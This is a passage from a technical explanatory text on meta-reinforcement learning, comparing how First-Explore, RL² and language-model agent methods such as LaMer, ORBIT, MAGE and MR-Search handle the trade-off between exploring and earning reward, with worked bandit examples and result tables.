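DREAM suits tasks where reward during exploration doesn't matter. Often, though, the designer wants as much reward as possible over the whole trial, including exploration. Norman and Clune's *First-Explore, then Exploit*, first posted in 2023 and revised in 2024, addresses this case. It argues that trial return can be a poor training objective even when it is what the designer wants to maximize. Its method, First-Explore, trains an exploration policy and an exploitation policy on other objectives, then looks for the combination of the two with the highest trial return.

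### How training on trial return can suppress exploration

Norman and Clune describe a failure that occurs when maximising total reward requires exploratory actions that forgo immediate reward, but these actions raise the total only if the agent then reliably exploits what it has learned.

The simplest example in the First-Explore paper is a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. One arm always gives a reward of 0.5. Each of the other nine has its own average reward, which varies from game to game around a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and single rewards vary around that average. The safe arm is better than a typical other arm, but the best of the nine typically averages about 1.5. Trying each of the nine once yields roughly 4.5 less reward than pulling the safe arm nine times. An agent that then stays with an arm averaging 1.5 makes up the loss in about five pulls, with more than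 80 left.

Exploring is clearly worthwhile for a competent player, but a network with random starting weights may find an arm that yields 2 and then pull a different one. For this agent, an unknown arm yields 0 on average, the safe arm yields 0.5, and later pulls don't recover the difference. The training algorithm therefore correctly makes the agent more likely to pull the safe arm. Soon the agent pulls only that arm, so it never gets the experience from which it could learn to stay with a good one.

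Exploration earned almost no credit at first in the sign-reading task used to test DREAM, but here it earns negative credit, so training discourages the agent from exploring.

The 2023 version of *First-Explore, then Exploit* calls exploration of this kind "sacrificial" and contrasts it with "coincidental" exploration, where an agent picks up information while trying to earn reward. For example, a chess player explores sacrificially by paying for lessons and coincidentally by learning from ordinary matches. Most of the bandits on which RL² did well allow coincidental exploration, because an untried arm looks about as good as any other.

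### Two policies with different rewards

First-Explore keeps a record, called the context, of the exploration episodes in a trial. In each round of training, the exploration policy plays one episode using the context so far, and First-Explore adds that episode to the context. The exploitation policy then plays an episode using the enlarged context, but this episode is not added.

The exploitation policy aims for a high return in its own episode. The exploration policy aims to make that return higher. The 2023 version defines the value of an exploration episode $\tau$, given a context $c$, as

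$$v(\tau\mid c)=\mathbb{E}\big[G(\tau^{\text{exploit}})\mid c\cup\{\tau\}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[G(\tau^{\text{exploit}})\mid c\big]$$

where $G(\tau^{\text{exploit}})$ is the return of an exploitation episode. The last term is the same whatever the exploration policy does in $\tau$, so training can leave it out. The exploration policy's reward is then simply the return of the exploitation episode that follows. If it pulls an unknown arm and receives −1, and the exploitation policy then pulls the safe arm and receives 0.5, the exploration policy's score is 0.5. The −1 affects it only as information.

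Like First-Explore, E-RL² ignores reward from early episodes, but it has to use the later reward to credit several exploration episodes at once. First-Explore instead runs a separate test after each exploration episode. Unlike DREAM, it doesn't need problem IDs.

Norman and Clune acknowledge that without IDs, learning to explore and learning to exploit still depend on each other. But lost reward no longer drives the exploration policy towards the safe arm, so it can keep trying arms more or less at random until the exploitation policy has learned to use the results. Better exploration then starts to earn credit. This helps less in tasks where random behaviour almost never uncovers anything useful, such as a room with a sign behind a barrier. For very hard tasks, Norman and Clune expect to need a curriculum that starts with easier ones.

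### Learning from record-setting episodes

In their experiments, Norman and Clune trained both policies by imitation. The policies play a batch of trials, and a copy of the network learns to reproduce the actions from "maximal" exploitation episodes and "informative" exploration episodes. An exploitation episode is maximal if its return equals or beats the best exploitation return so far in that trial. An exploration episode is informative if the exploitation episode right after it beats that best return. The first episode has no earlier return to compare with, so the researchers set a starting value, which was 0 in every domain.

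The exploration and exploitation policies share one transformer and differ only in its final layer. Suppose the exploitation returns in a trial are 0, 1, 1, 0.5 and 2. All the exploitation episodes except the fourth are maximal, because only the fourth had a lower return than an earlier one. Only the second and fifth exploration episodes are informative, because only they led to a new record. The improved copy periodically replaces the policies that play, and the process repeats.

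A lucky payout can also set a record, so some episodes get the wrong label. Norman and Clune reply that the labels are correct in expectation. Still, imitating record-setting episodes differs slightly from maximising average return, because it favours actions with variable payouts. In the bandit, only the safe arm has a payout that never varies, so this training method may also have helped First-Explore leave it.

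### Where trial return comes back in

After training, the designer runs the two policies on new tasks from the same distribution, with $k$ exploration episodes followed by exploitation for the rest of the $n$ episodes, and compares different values of $k$. The chosen value is

$$k^*=\arg\max_k\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}G(\tau_i^{\text{explore}})+\sum_{i=k+1}^{n}G(\tau_i^{\text{exploit}})\right]$$

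First-Explore uses total reward over the trial only at this step, to choose $k$. Reward lost while exploring counts in full here, but it affects only $k$, not the behaviour of either policy. The exploitation policy is already skilled, so the comparison reflects the value of exploration to a competent agent.

This step takes little compute because it involves no retraining. With E-RL², by contrast, the designer must fix the number of exploration episodes before training. Separate training runs of First-Explore on one version of the bandit produced different values of $k$, depending on how good their two policies were.

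### Results in three domains

Norman and Clune compared First-Explore with RL², with VariBAD, which infers a belief about the task, and with HyperX, which adds exploration bonuses that fade during training. The table shows average total reward per trial over five training runs.

| Agent | Bandit with a safe arm | Dark Treasure Rooms | Ray Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
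| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | not included | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | not included | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| Random actions | 5.2 | −5.5 | −0.23 |

In the bandit, four of the five RL² runs learned to pull only the safe arm and earned exactly 50. The average implies that the fifth earned about 80. First-Explore earned almost nothing for about ten pulls, then abruptly began earning nearly the maximum reward. It also beat Thompson sampling, which earned 123.3, and UCB1, which earned 116.8. Norman and Clune left out VariBAD and HyperX because they couldn't get them to work well even on an easier version of the game.

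In the 2023 version, Norman and Clune tested the quality of exploration separately, on a bandit without a safe arm. They gave records of play from different policies to the same hand-written exploitation rule. The rule performed worse with records from an agent that always exploited than with records of random pulls. With First-Explore's records, it at first performed as well as with records from trying the arms in order, and later performed better.

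A Dark Treasure Room is a nine-by-nine grid with eight hidden objects. The agent starts in the middle, knows only its own coordinates, and has nine steps per episode and ten episodes per trial. Stepping on an object gives a reward between −4 and 2, once per episode. Only a third of the objects are worth having, and those give 1 on average. Touching a new object therefore costs 1 on average, and going back to it in $m$ later episodes, if it turned out to be good, earns an expected $m/3$. The net gain is

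$$-1+\frac{m}{3}$$

which is positive only for more than three return visits. With nine episodes left after the first, the agent has to make the return visit successfully more than a third of the time. An agent that also walks back onto the bad objects needs to do better still.

RL² and VariBAD learned almost immediately to stay still. HyperX moved more, but mostly over squares it had already visited. Its reward rose slowly during training, which Norman and Clune attribute not to learning but to the agent no longer walking into traps as its bonus shrank. Training HyperX ten times as long produced the same slow rise to slightly below zero.

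First-Explore explored for two episodes and then exploited. Its total of 2.0 exceeds 1.78, the most an agent could earn by exploring perfectly for one episode and then exploiting. That limit follows from the formula above, since nine unseen squares contain 8/9 of an object on average and each object is worth at most −1 + 9/3 = 2.

Ray Maze requires much more perception. The agent moves through a random maze by turning and stepping forward, guided by 15 distance readings that also show where the goals are. Each of the three goals has a 30 percent chance of giving +1 and otherwise gives −1, and the agent can't tell which by looking. Only the first goal reached in an episode counts.

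Testing a new goal is worth −0.4 on the first visit, plus 0.3 for each episode that remains afterwards. In a trial of four episodes, a test is therefore worth 0.5 in the first episode, 0.2 in the second and −0.1 in the third. The best agent tests one goal, tests a second only if the first was bad, and then stops testing. This earns at most 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.64. First-Explore reached 0.47. RL² and VariBAD learned to turn on the spot in all their runs, which earns 0.

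### What the easier versions show about the cause

Norman and Clune also ran the bandit with a safe arm that always gives a reward of 0 instead of 0.5. RL² then earned 117.9, more than twice its earlier total, even though the safe arm was now worth less. First-Explore hardly changed, at 128.4. The strategy RL² learned in this version could earn at least 117.9 in the original by treating every reward from the safe arm as 0. Training on trial return therefore failed to find a good strategy that was available in the original version.

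This is strong evidence that the safe arm's immediate reward causes the failure, because nothing else about the game changes. Poor tuning or too little training is unlikely to explain RL²'s failure, because Norman and Clune tuned its settings separately for each version, which they didn't do for First-Explore, and trained it for about twice as long on the version where the safe arm gives immediate reward.

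In the easier treasure rooms, where objects give rewards between 0 and 2, First-Explore earned 11.1, VariBAD 9.6, HyperX 7.5 and RL² 7.2, so all of them learned to move around and collect reward. This comparison is less controlled than the one between the bandits, because without traps the agent no longer has to tell good objects from bad ones, which makes exploiting easier as well as exploring.

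Intermediate versions give evidence about the second condition. When the worst trap gives about −2.8, trying a new object becomes worthwhile after just over one return visit, so an agent can fail in most later episodes and still benefit from exploring. First-Explore earned 4.4 in this version, while the other three earned between 0.4 and 0.8. Either untrained agents are not even this reliable, or a small immediate loss is enough to stop exploration before reliability matters. Starting RL² from a network that already exploits well would help distinguish these explanations.

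First-Explore also led in the easier versions, so some of its advantage must have another source. It used a transformer and learned by imitation, whereas the other agents ran on existing VariBAD and HyperX code. Norman and Clune were surprised by this lead and claim an advantage only where exploring means giving up reward.

The experiments also don't show that an agent needs two policies to avoid the failure, because they don't include E-RL². *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also describes how RL² can collapse into locally greedy behaviour, but says that E-RL² mostly prevents this. Norman and Clune object to E-RL²'s fixed exploration phase and its credit assignment, but they did not measure how much either matters in these domains.

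Training on trial return doesn't always fail when exploring means giving up immediate reward. One RL² run partly overcame the problem, and the agent in Wang and colleagues' game learned to give up immediate reward to pull the informative eleventh arm. Rentschler and Roberts found exploration without a separate objective, which is also compatible with the failure in other settings. Their training data came from random actions, so their agent kept seeing results from every arm, however low its estimates were, and their bandit had no arm with a guaranteed reward to choose instead.

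*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes AdA, a large DeepMind agent trained in simulated 3D worlds to maximise discounted reward over the whole trial. Norman and Clune write, by contrast, that AdA always maximised the return of its current episode and may therefore struggle to forgo reward. The only evidence for this is that AdA scored the same in its first episode whether the trial had one episode or eight, which may be optimal for its tasks or a limitation of its training.

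### One episode ahead and a fixed switch

The exploration policy is trained only to improve the next exploitation episode. Norman and Clune illustrate the problem with someone who explores a plain over four days, starting from the centre each morning. Walking outward in a spiral covers as much new ground on the first day as any other route, but on the second day the explorer has to cross that ground again to reach anything new. Searching one quarter of the plain each day is just as good on the first day and much better over four, yet First-Explore's training doesn't favour it. An exploration episode that finds a key also gets no credit if the agent needs another exploration episode to find the door. Norman and Clune suggest rewarding each exploration episode with a weighted sum of all later exploitation returns.

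First-Explore also switches to exploitation after the same number of episodes in every task, even if it was lucky early on. In Ray Maze, the best agent uses the result of testing one goal to decide whether to test a second. An agent that always explores for one episode and then avoids untested goals can earn at most −0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.5. First-Explore's 0.47 is close to this, so its shortfall from the optimal 0.64 may be due more to the fixed switch than to poor navigation. Norman and Clune propose training a classifier to decide when the agent has explored enough.

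### An explorer that penalties barely restrain

An exploration policy that isn't penalized for its own losses can be dangerous outside a simulation. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef trying a new recipe in someone's home. A bad dinner is acceptable while the robot learns, but injuring someone or damaging the kitchen is not. If the designer expresses all three as negative reward, none directly restrains the exploration policy, just as masked penalties don't restrain an E-RL² agent in its exploratory episodes.

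Penalties do affect the choice of $k$. A designer who sees heavy losses from exploration may choose fewer exploration episodes, but the robot will be no more careful in the ones that remain.

In the 2023 version's bandit problem, the exploration policy shows the same indifference in a harmless form. In every training run, its average reward fell steadily after it had identified the good arms, and eventually became negative. Norman and Clune think the policy was returning to arms that had given low rewards to check whether those rewards were due to chance.

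The 2023 version of First-Explore suggests an infinite penalty for danger or damage in the training of both policies, but concedes that this might prevent effective training. The revised version proposes a safety penalty for the exploration policy, alongside its usual reward. It argues that an agent trained this way could adapt more safely than an ordinary reinforcement learner, because it would have learned to avoid risky actions before entering a new task. Neither version tests its proposal.

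Later work on other meta-RL systems treats harm as a separate quantity. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the agent a limit on harm such as unsafe contact, and a higher limit leads to bolder exploration and higher return. With its method, return rose and harm fell as the agent gained experience in a task, while MAML with a penalty for harm failed to adapt both safely and well. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, estimate the probability that an agent will stay out of unsafe regions indefinitely, given its physical state and its belief about the task. They use this estimate to filter actions and constrain training.

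A filter of this kind could in principle restrain First-Explore's exploration policy without changing its objective. But the estimate depends on the agent's belief, which is least certain at the start of a new task, when the exploration policy chooses the actions.

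## Language-model agents trained over several attempts

A language model acting as an agent reads a description of its situation, writes out some reasoning and names its next action, such as a move in a game or a click on a web page. It remembers earlier episodes as text in its context window, the stretch of text it can read at once. As in RL², the weights stay fixed during a trial. But a language model has already learned from vast amounts of text, so even before meta-training it can follow the rules of a game and make some use of a note about an earlier mistake.

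Reinforcement learning for language-model agents usually scores each episode separately. LaMer, the method in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), instead scores up to three attempts at the same task together as one trial. RL² also counts reward over the whole trial, but LaMer discounts later attempts and ends the trial at the first success.

### Three attempts and a cross-episode discount

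Suppose the task is a Minesweeper board. If the model clears the board, it gets a reward of 10 and the trial ends. If it hits a mine, it gets 0 and writes a reflection on what went wrong, with a plan for the next attempt. It then starts the same board again, with its earlier moves and reflections in the context window.

The return for an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ is

$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}$$

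Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, and $g_0^{(m)}$ is the return of a later attempt $m$. The $N=3$ attempts are numbered from 0. The cross-episode discount $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ sets how much credit an action gets for success in later attempts, and Jiang and colleagues usually set it to 0.6. Ignoring discounting within attempts, each move in a failed first attempt gets a credit of 6 if the second attempt succeeds and 3.6 if only the third does. Training also uses the reward from the next attempt to improve the reflections.

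### Why one success is enough

Duan and colleagues' maze agent could collect the reward for the target in every episode. A LaMer agent can collect its reward only once. Let $P_k$ be the probability of at least one success within $k$ attempts, a measure that researchers call pass@k. As a share of the full reward, the expected score is then

$$P_1+\gamma_{\text{traj}}(P_2-P_1)+\gamma_{\text{traj}}^2(P_3-P_2)$$

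At $\gamma_{\text{traj}}=0.6$, this equals $0.4P_1+0.24P_2+0.36P_3$. At $\gamma_{\text{traj}}=1$, only $P_3$ remains, so the agent has no reason to prefer an early success to a late one.

Under this rule, what an agent learns in an attempt is useful later only if that attempt fails. Deliberately failing a first attempt that was certain to succeed lowers the score from 10 to 6, even if the second attempt is certain to succeed. Exploration therefore raises the expected score mainly when the agent would probably fail anyway. Suppose that an agent playing directly has a 50 percent chance of success on the first attempt and a 10 percent chance on each later one. Exploring more lowers the chance on the first attempt to 40 percent but raises it to 60 percent on each later attempt. The expected score rises from about 5.5 to 6.7, so the objective rewards giving up some early success for information.

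### Scores at the first and third attempt

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on three main tasks. In Sokoban, the agent pushes two boxes onto target squares and can get them stuck against walls. MineSweeper has three hidden mines on a six-by-six board. In Webshop, the agent searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a description. The strongest single-episode baseline used GiGPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that LaMer also used as its optimiser. The table shows success rates in percent.

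| Task | Baseline, 1 attempt | LaMer, 1 attempt | Baseline, 3 attempts | Baseline with memory, 3 attempts | LaMer, 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 89.1 |

LaMer did worse than the baseline on the first attempt at two of the three tasks, but better on all three by the third attempt. (The paper's abstract swaps the gains for MineSweeper and Webshop.) The difference is clearest right after a failure. Of the problems it failed on the first attempt, LaMer solved about 40 percent on the second in MineSweeper, 52 percent in Webshop and 17 percent in Sokoban, compared with 6, 5 and 3 percent for the baseline.

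In the main comparison, the baseline had no record of its earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the same kind of memory as LaMer, it gained about four points on Sokoban and five on MineSweeper, and lost one on Webshop. Memory alone therefore explains only a small part of LaMer's lead, although the baseline had not been trained to use it.

For each task, an update used 24 attempts, which were independent for the baseline and grouped into eight trials of three for LaMer. LaMer took about twice as long to train because the attempts in a trial must run in sequence. It also had only a third as many first attempts to learn from as the baseline. That alone could explain its lower first-attempt scores, even if it was not sacrificing reward to gather information. With another model, Llama 3.1 8B, LaMer was ahead from the first attempt, by 47.7 to 39.1 percent on MineSweeper and 17.6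 to 5.9 percent on Sokoban, so the method does not necessarily lead to a weaker start.

LaMer also outperformed single-episode training on tasks outside the training set. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of chore and tested them on two others. LaMer succeeded in 81.0 percent of tasks that involved cooling an object and putting it away, compared with 58.1 percent for single-episode training. On tasks that involved putting away two objects, the figures were 50.2 and 36.0 percent.

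### What the discount and the notes contribute

Jiang and colleagues also trained agents with other cross-episode discounts. Success within three attempts was highest with a discount of 0.6 for Sokoban and Webshop and 0.9 for MineSweeper. They attribute this to tasks differing in how much weight long-term reward should get.

Another possible explanation for the better results at a discount of 0.6 across attempts is a training difficulty. At a discount of 1, the objective measures exactly success within three attempts, apart from the discount within attempts. If training always found the best policy, values near 1 should therefore do best on this measure in every task. But later success is a noisy signal about the moves of an earlier attempt, and a lower discount reduces that noise.

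The memory ablation had a larger effect. It compared agents that carried forward only the record of earlier moves, only the written reflections, or both.

| Memory across attempts | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of moves only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Agents given only reflections did best on every task. Jiang and colleagues suspect this is because reflections are more focused than the full record. On Sokoban, agents given only the record did worse than the single-episode baseline, so LaMer's gain there depends entirely on the reflections.

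Good results don't show that the reasoning in the reflections is sound. In one published MineSweeper reflection, the agent recommends a cell because no open cell touches it, but then says the same cell touches one showing a 2, which must be open because it shows a number.

### Whether the training induces exploration

The title of the LaMer paper attributes exploration to the training, and the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) repeats that LaMer agents explore strategically in early episodes. The paper's direct evidence is a measure of trajectory diversity. Jiang and colleagues sampled many runs of each task, grouped the identical ones and computed the entropy of the resulting distribution,

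$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of runs that follow trajectory $i$. Entropy is zero if every run is the same and highest if all are different. The untrained model had the highest entropy, the single-episode agents had lower entropy, and LaMer was in between.

This ranking shows the weakness of the measure, since the untrained model was the most varied but solved only 4.5 percent of MineSweeper boards on its first attempt. Conversely, an agent that walks straight to an informative sign every time, as DREAM learned to do, can have an entropy of zero. In *Learning to Explore*, Hua, Yue and Ren (2026) make a related objection to using entropy to guide exploration, which is that an agent may be unsure what to do and still choose actions from which it learns nothing new.

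Variety can also raise the score without any learning between attempts. Suppose one of three keys opens a box and the agent has three tries. If it always tries the same key, it succeeds a third of the time. If it picks a key at random each time and remembers nothing, it succeeds 70 percent of the time. If it remembers which keys failed and tries the others, it always succeeds. The second and third agents both vary their choices, but only the third uses information from earlier attempts, so variety alone doesn't show that an agent is learning between them. Some researchers use "exploration" for variety of this kind. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, train models to produce sets of answers with different reasoning strategies, and report higher pass@k.

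Sokoban poses a different problem for the claim, because the agent sees the whole board, its instructions contain the rules, and each attempt starts from the same position. No fact about the task is hidden, so a perfect planner would learn nothing from a first attempt, and the value of information in Lidayan and colleagues' sense is zero.

A weak planner can still learn from an attempt that its plan fails. It may discover, for instance, that the third push leaves a box stuck in a corner, which it could have worked out before moving. (Jiang and colleagues switched off the model's extended reasoning mode and limited each output to 1,024 tokens, or word fragments.) The attempt then takes the place of planning ahead. This would explain why a diagnosis of the failure helped so much more than the bare record of moves. The rise from 42.4 to 55.9 percent is a real improvement, but it is better described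 as learning from mistakes than as exploration.

MineSweeper does have hidden facts. A failed attempt reveals at least one mine, and the number on each opened cell narrows down the rest. But the agent gathers this information simply by trying to win. In First-Explore's terms, such exploration can be coincidental, and the published results don't show whether LaMer ever opened a riskier cell because its number would be more useful in the next attempt. Researchers could test this by training agents with the same memory and reflections but giving early moves no credit for later success. Two of the later papers ran similar controls.

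### Counting every success

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the trial going after a success. Their system, ORBIT, always plays three episodes, and its score is the number it wins, with no discount and no required reflection. An agent that succeeds in the first episode and can repeat its success scores 3. If it first succeeds in the second or third, it scores 2 or 1. As shares of the maximum, these scores are 1, 0.67 and 0.33, close to the 1, 0.6 and 0.36 that LaMer gives for a single success. The two objectives therefore put similar pressure on the agent to succeed early, but ORBIT also rewards repeating the success, so the agent benefits from remembering a solution it found by luck.

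Lin and colleagues trained agents on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and blackjack, and tested them on two they had not seen. One is a maze in which the agent sees only the squares around it. The other is Mastermind, in which the agent works out a hidden sequence from feedback on its guesses. It gets only three guesses per episode, so it often needs evidence from earlier episodes. The table gives success in the third episode for an 8-billion-parameter model.

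| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 22% | 27% |
| Single-episode reward | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

Mastermind gives stronger evidence than the maze, because single-episode training on the same games left the model slightly worse than before. In the maze, single-episode training accounted for most of the improvement.

Lin and colleagues measured exploration more directly than Jiang and colleagues, by counting the new maze states an agent visited after a failure. In the second episode, the base model visited 1.64 new states on average, the single-episode agent 4.11 and ORBIT 4.69. After two failures, the averages were 0.94, 1.27 and 1.48, in the same order. ORBIT varied its route the most, but in the second episode single-episode training achieved most of the same increase over the base model. The comparison is rough because each average covers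 only the mazes that agent failed, and a stronger agent tends to fail the harder ones.

Larger models gained most in the third episode and little in the first, where the 14-billion-parameter version could even start worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their early episodes to gather information. But in this comparison, they used each model's training checkpoint with the best third-episode score, which favours late success whatever the agents do early on.

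### Rewarding improvement over the last attempt

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, name the reward of the final episode as their objective. They don't mask the earlier episodes, as E-RL² does. Instead, each episode earns its improvement over the one before,

$$\mathcal{R}_n=R(\tau_n)-R(\tau_{n-1}),\qquad R(\tau_0)=0$$

where $R(\tau_n)$ is the reward of episode $n$. Over three episodes, the sum is $R_1+(R_2-R_1)+(R_3-R_2)=R_3$. Failing twice and then succeeding scores as much as succeeding throughout, so the first two episodes are effectively a free exploration phase. DREAM's exploration reward is also a sum of such changes.

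The terms cancel in this way only if every improvement counts in full. In the experiments, Yang and colleagues used a cross-episode discount of 0.6. If it works as in LaMer, the credit for actions in the first episode depends on

$$0.4R_1+0.24R_2+0.36R_3$$

and the first episode counts for more than the last. Their printed formula differs slightly from LaMer's. It adds the full return of each later episode, which already includes the episodes after it, so the third improvement enters twice. The weights then become 0.4, −0.12 and 0.72. On either reading, success in the first episode still counts, and the agents did not train on final-episode reward alone.

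MAGE also trains against opponents with different styles of play in tic-tac-toe and a small version of poker. The hidden part of the task is the opponent's strategy, which the agent can infer from earlier games. Against one tic-tac-toe opponent, MAGE reached a success rate of 67.2 percent, compared with 60.2 percent for LaMer and 41.4 percent for single-episode training. On Webshop, MAGE reached 100 percent by the fifth episode. The LaMer agent that Yang and colleagues trained for comparison reached 70.3 percent, but Jiang and colleagues report 89.1 percent for it within three attempts. The set-ups differ, for example in the use of the model's reasoning mode, so the size of MAGE's lead is uncertain.

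Yang and colleagues also compared three rewards with the same model and trial structure. Rewarding improvement worked best, reaching 91.4 percent on ALFWorld and 100 on Webshop. Cumulative reward, as in LaMer, reached 89.8 percent on ALFWorld but improved by less than one point across attempts on Webshop. When each episode was credited only with its own reward, agents still improved between attempts but had lower final success. Credit across episodes therefore helped, though evidently not in every form. The small gain on Webshop was probably due more to the difficulty of training on cumulative reward than to the behaviour it favours, since Jiang and colleagues' agents improved by 21 points on the same benchmark with a similar objective.

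### Searching without knowing whether the answer was right

An agent can stop at its first success only if it can detect that success. MR-Search, the system in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, is not told whether its answers are correct. It searches a copy of Wikipedia, answers the question, reflects and tries again. The reward is used in training but is not an input to the agent. The objective is the undiscounted number of correct answers over all attempts, so the agent gains by keeping a right answer as well as by correcting a wrong one.

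With a 7-billion-parameter model, MR-Search answered 46.0 percent of questions correctly on average across seven test sets, compared with 42.1 percent for Search-R1, which trains on single episodes. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 41.4 and 34.7 percent.

One ablation set the discount between attempts to zero. The agent still reflected and tried again, but early attempts got no credit for later correct answers. Its average fell to 43.8 percent, close to the 43.5 percent listed for Search-R1. Most of the benefit therefore came from credit across attempts rather than from reflection alone. This is better evidence than trajectory diversity that the objective changes what an agent does early on. However, the agent may have learned to produce better early drafts to correct, rather than to search for information that was useful only later.

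The paper also tried masking the reward from the first two attempts, so that only the last two were rewarded. On ASearcher, a set of questions that require long searches, masking raised the score from 41.3 to 43.2 percent. It lowered the score on the other seven sets, for instance from 43.6 to 39.4 percent on 2Wiki, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. A plausible reason is that the first answer is often right on easier questions, so masking discards a useful training signal. When the first answer is rarely right, rewarding it may teach the agent to settle on an answer too soon.

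### Swapping the explorer and the exploiter

An agent can score higher in a late episode because it gathered better information or because it made better use of the same information. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes by switching agents partway through a trial. One agent plays the first episodes, and another receives the record of those episodes and plays the rest. When different first agents are paired with the same second agent, any difference in later reward must come from how the first agents explored.

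Each trial consists of ten related games. In number guessing, the agent is told only that the target lies between 1 and 1,000, but the targets always come from a small hidden set, such as 137 and 793. A good agent starts with binary search, halving the range with each guess, and tries the recurring numbers once it notices them. Three commercial models without this training, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, often kept using binary search to the end.

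Mittal and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to maximize its reward either in single games or over a whole trial of ten games. Whole-trial training raised number-guessing reward from 3.36 to 5.78 out of 10. They also tested pairs of agents, in which an explorer played the first games of a trial and an exploiter played the rest. Using the whole-trial agent instead of the single-game agent as explorer raised reward in the later games by 0.7 to 17.4 percent, depending on when the swap took place and which agent was the exploiter. Using it as exploiter raised that reward by 13.0 to 30.1 percent. Whole-trial training therefore mainly taught the model to use what it had seen in this task, which leaves little room for better exploration because any agent that finds the target learns one of the recurring numbers. In other games, the relative size of the two gains varied.

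Part of this skill transferred to new tasks. On hidden patterns not used in training, whole-trial training still beat single-game training in five of six games, by 6.11 to 4.03 in number guessing. To test transfer to entirely new games, Mittal and colleagues trained on three games and tested on a fourth. Total reward was 14 percent higher on average than for the untrained model, but they did not include single-game training in this test, so general practice at games might explain the gain. In number guessing, the transferred agent's reward was 9 percent lower in the last game than in the first, which does not suggest adaptation.

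### A separate reward for exploring

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, gave exploration its own objective. Before receiving a task, their agent spends a number of steps looking around, then summarises what it found. For each environment, they prepared a list of places, objects and possible interactions that a competent explorer should discover. The exploration reward is the share of this list that the agent covers:

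$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{checkpoints found}}{\text{all checkpoints}}$$

They trained the same models on task success alone, on coverage alone, or on a mix of five task runs for every exploration run. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average success in a science simulation, a crafting game and ALFWorld.

| Training reward | Success without exploring first | Success after exploring |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 23.4% | 21.2% |
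| Task success | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Coverage | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Only the agents with a coverage reward benefited from exploring first. Training on task success had reduced this model's coverage from 28.5 to 18.8 percent. This may be partly because an agent that has only practised set tasks is poorly prepared for an instruction to explore without one. Not all language models explore so little. Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model, covered 89.5 percent of the checkpoints when Ye and colleagues simply asked it to explore.

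Ye and colleagues then gave the findings of different explorers to the same untrained model and had it carry out the task. The explorer trained on both rewards covered more of the environment at every step limit, and with enough steps its findings led to more success. After only ten steps of exploration, the findings of either trained explorer made the model do worse than it did without any.

Every item on the list counts equally toward coverage, whether or not a later task requires it, so the designer has to decide in advance what is worth finding. DREAM's information bottleneck addresses this drawback.

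Hua and colleagues try to make exploration more selective. Their agent keeps notes, and a second network estimates how typical these notes are of runs that go on to succeed. The exploration reward is either the estimate for the current notes or a discounted estimate for the notes with the new observation added, whichever is larger. The agent therefore earns extra reward for exploring only if the new observation raises the estimate by more than the discount lowers it. Hua and colleagues report gains of 20 to 60 percent over existing methods across four environments.

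They also instructed agents without this reward to try alternative actions in unfamiliar situations. On AndroidWorld, where agents operate phone apps, the instruction lowered the success of LaMer-trained agents by 3.3 to 4.9 points at all three model sizes.

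## One small problem solved under each objective

The systems described so far differ in their tasks, networks and training algorithms as well as their objectives, so it is hard to tell how much of an agent's behaviour comes from the objective alone. Solving the same invented problem under each objective, with a problem small enough to solve by hand, removes the other differences.

An agent chooses between two arms. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm B gives a reward of 1 on every pull in 30 percent of tasks and 0 on every pull in the rest. Each episode is one pull, and a trial is $n$ pulls in the same task. The agent has learned these odds in meta-training, but at the start of a trial it has not observed which kind of task it faces.

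A first pull of B earns 0.3 on average, which is 0.2 less than A. After that pull, the agent knows whether B pays and has nothing more to learn. If B pays, the agent stays with B, and otherwise it goes back to A, so each later pull earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 on average, or 0.15 more than A. The objectives differ in how they count the initial loss of 0.2 and the later gains of 0.15 per pull.

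### Scoring one pull or the whole trial

If training scores each pull separately, A is always the best choice, because its expected reward is 0.5 and B's is 0.3. The agent never finds out whether B gives a reward, however long the trial lasts.

Under trial return, pulling A throughout earns $0.5n$. Pulling B first is better if

$$0.3+0.65(n-1)>0.5n$$

which holds when $n$ is greater than 7/3, so from three pulls upward. With two pulls, B first earns 0.95 and A throughout earns 1. With three pulls, the totals are 1.6 and 1.5, and with ten they are 6.15 and 5. There is no reason to put B off, since each pull of A beforehand gives up one later gain of 0.15.

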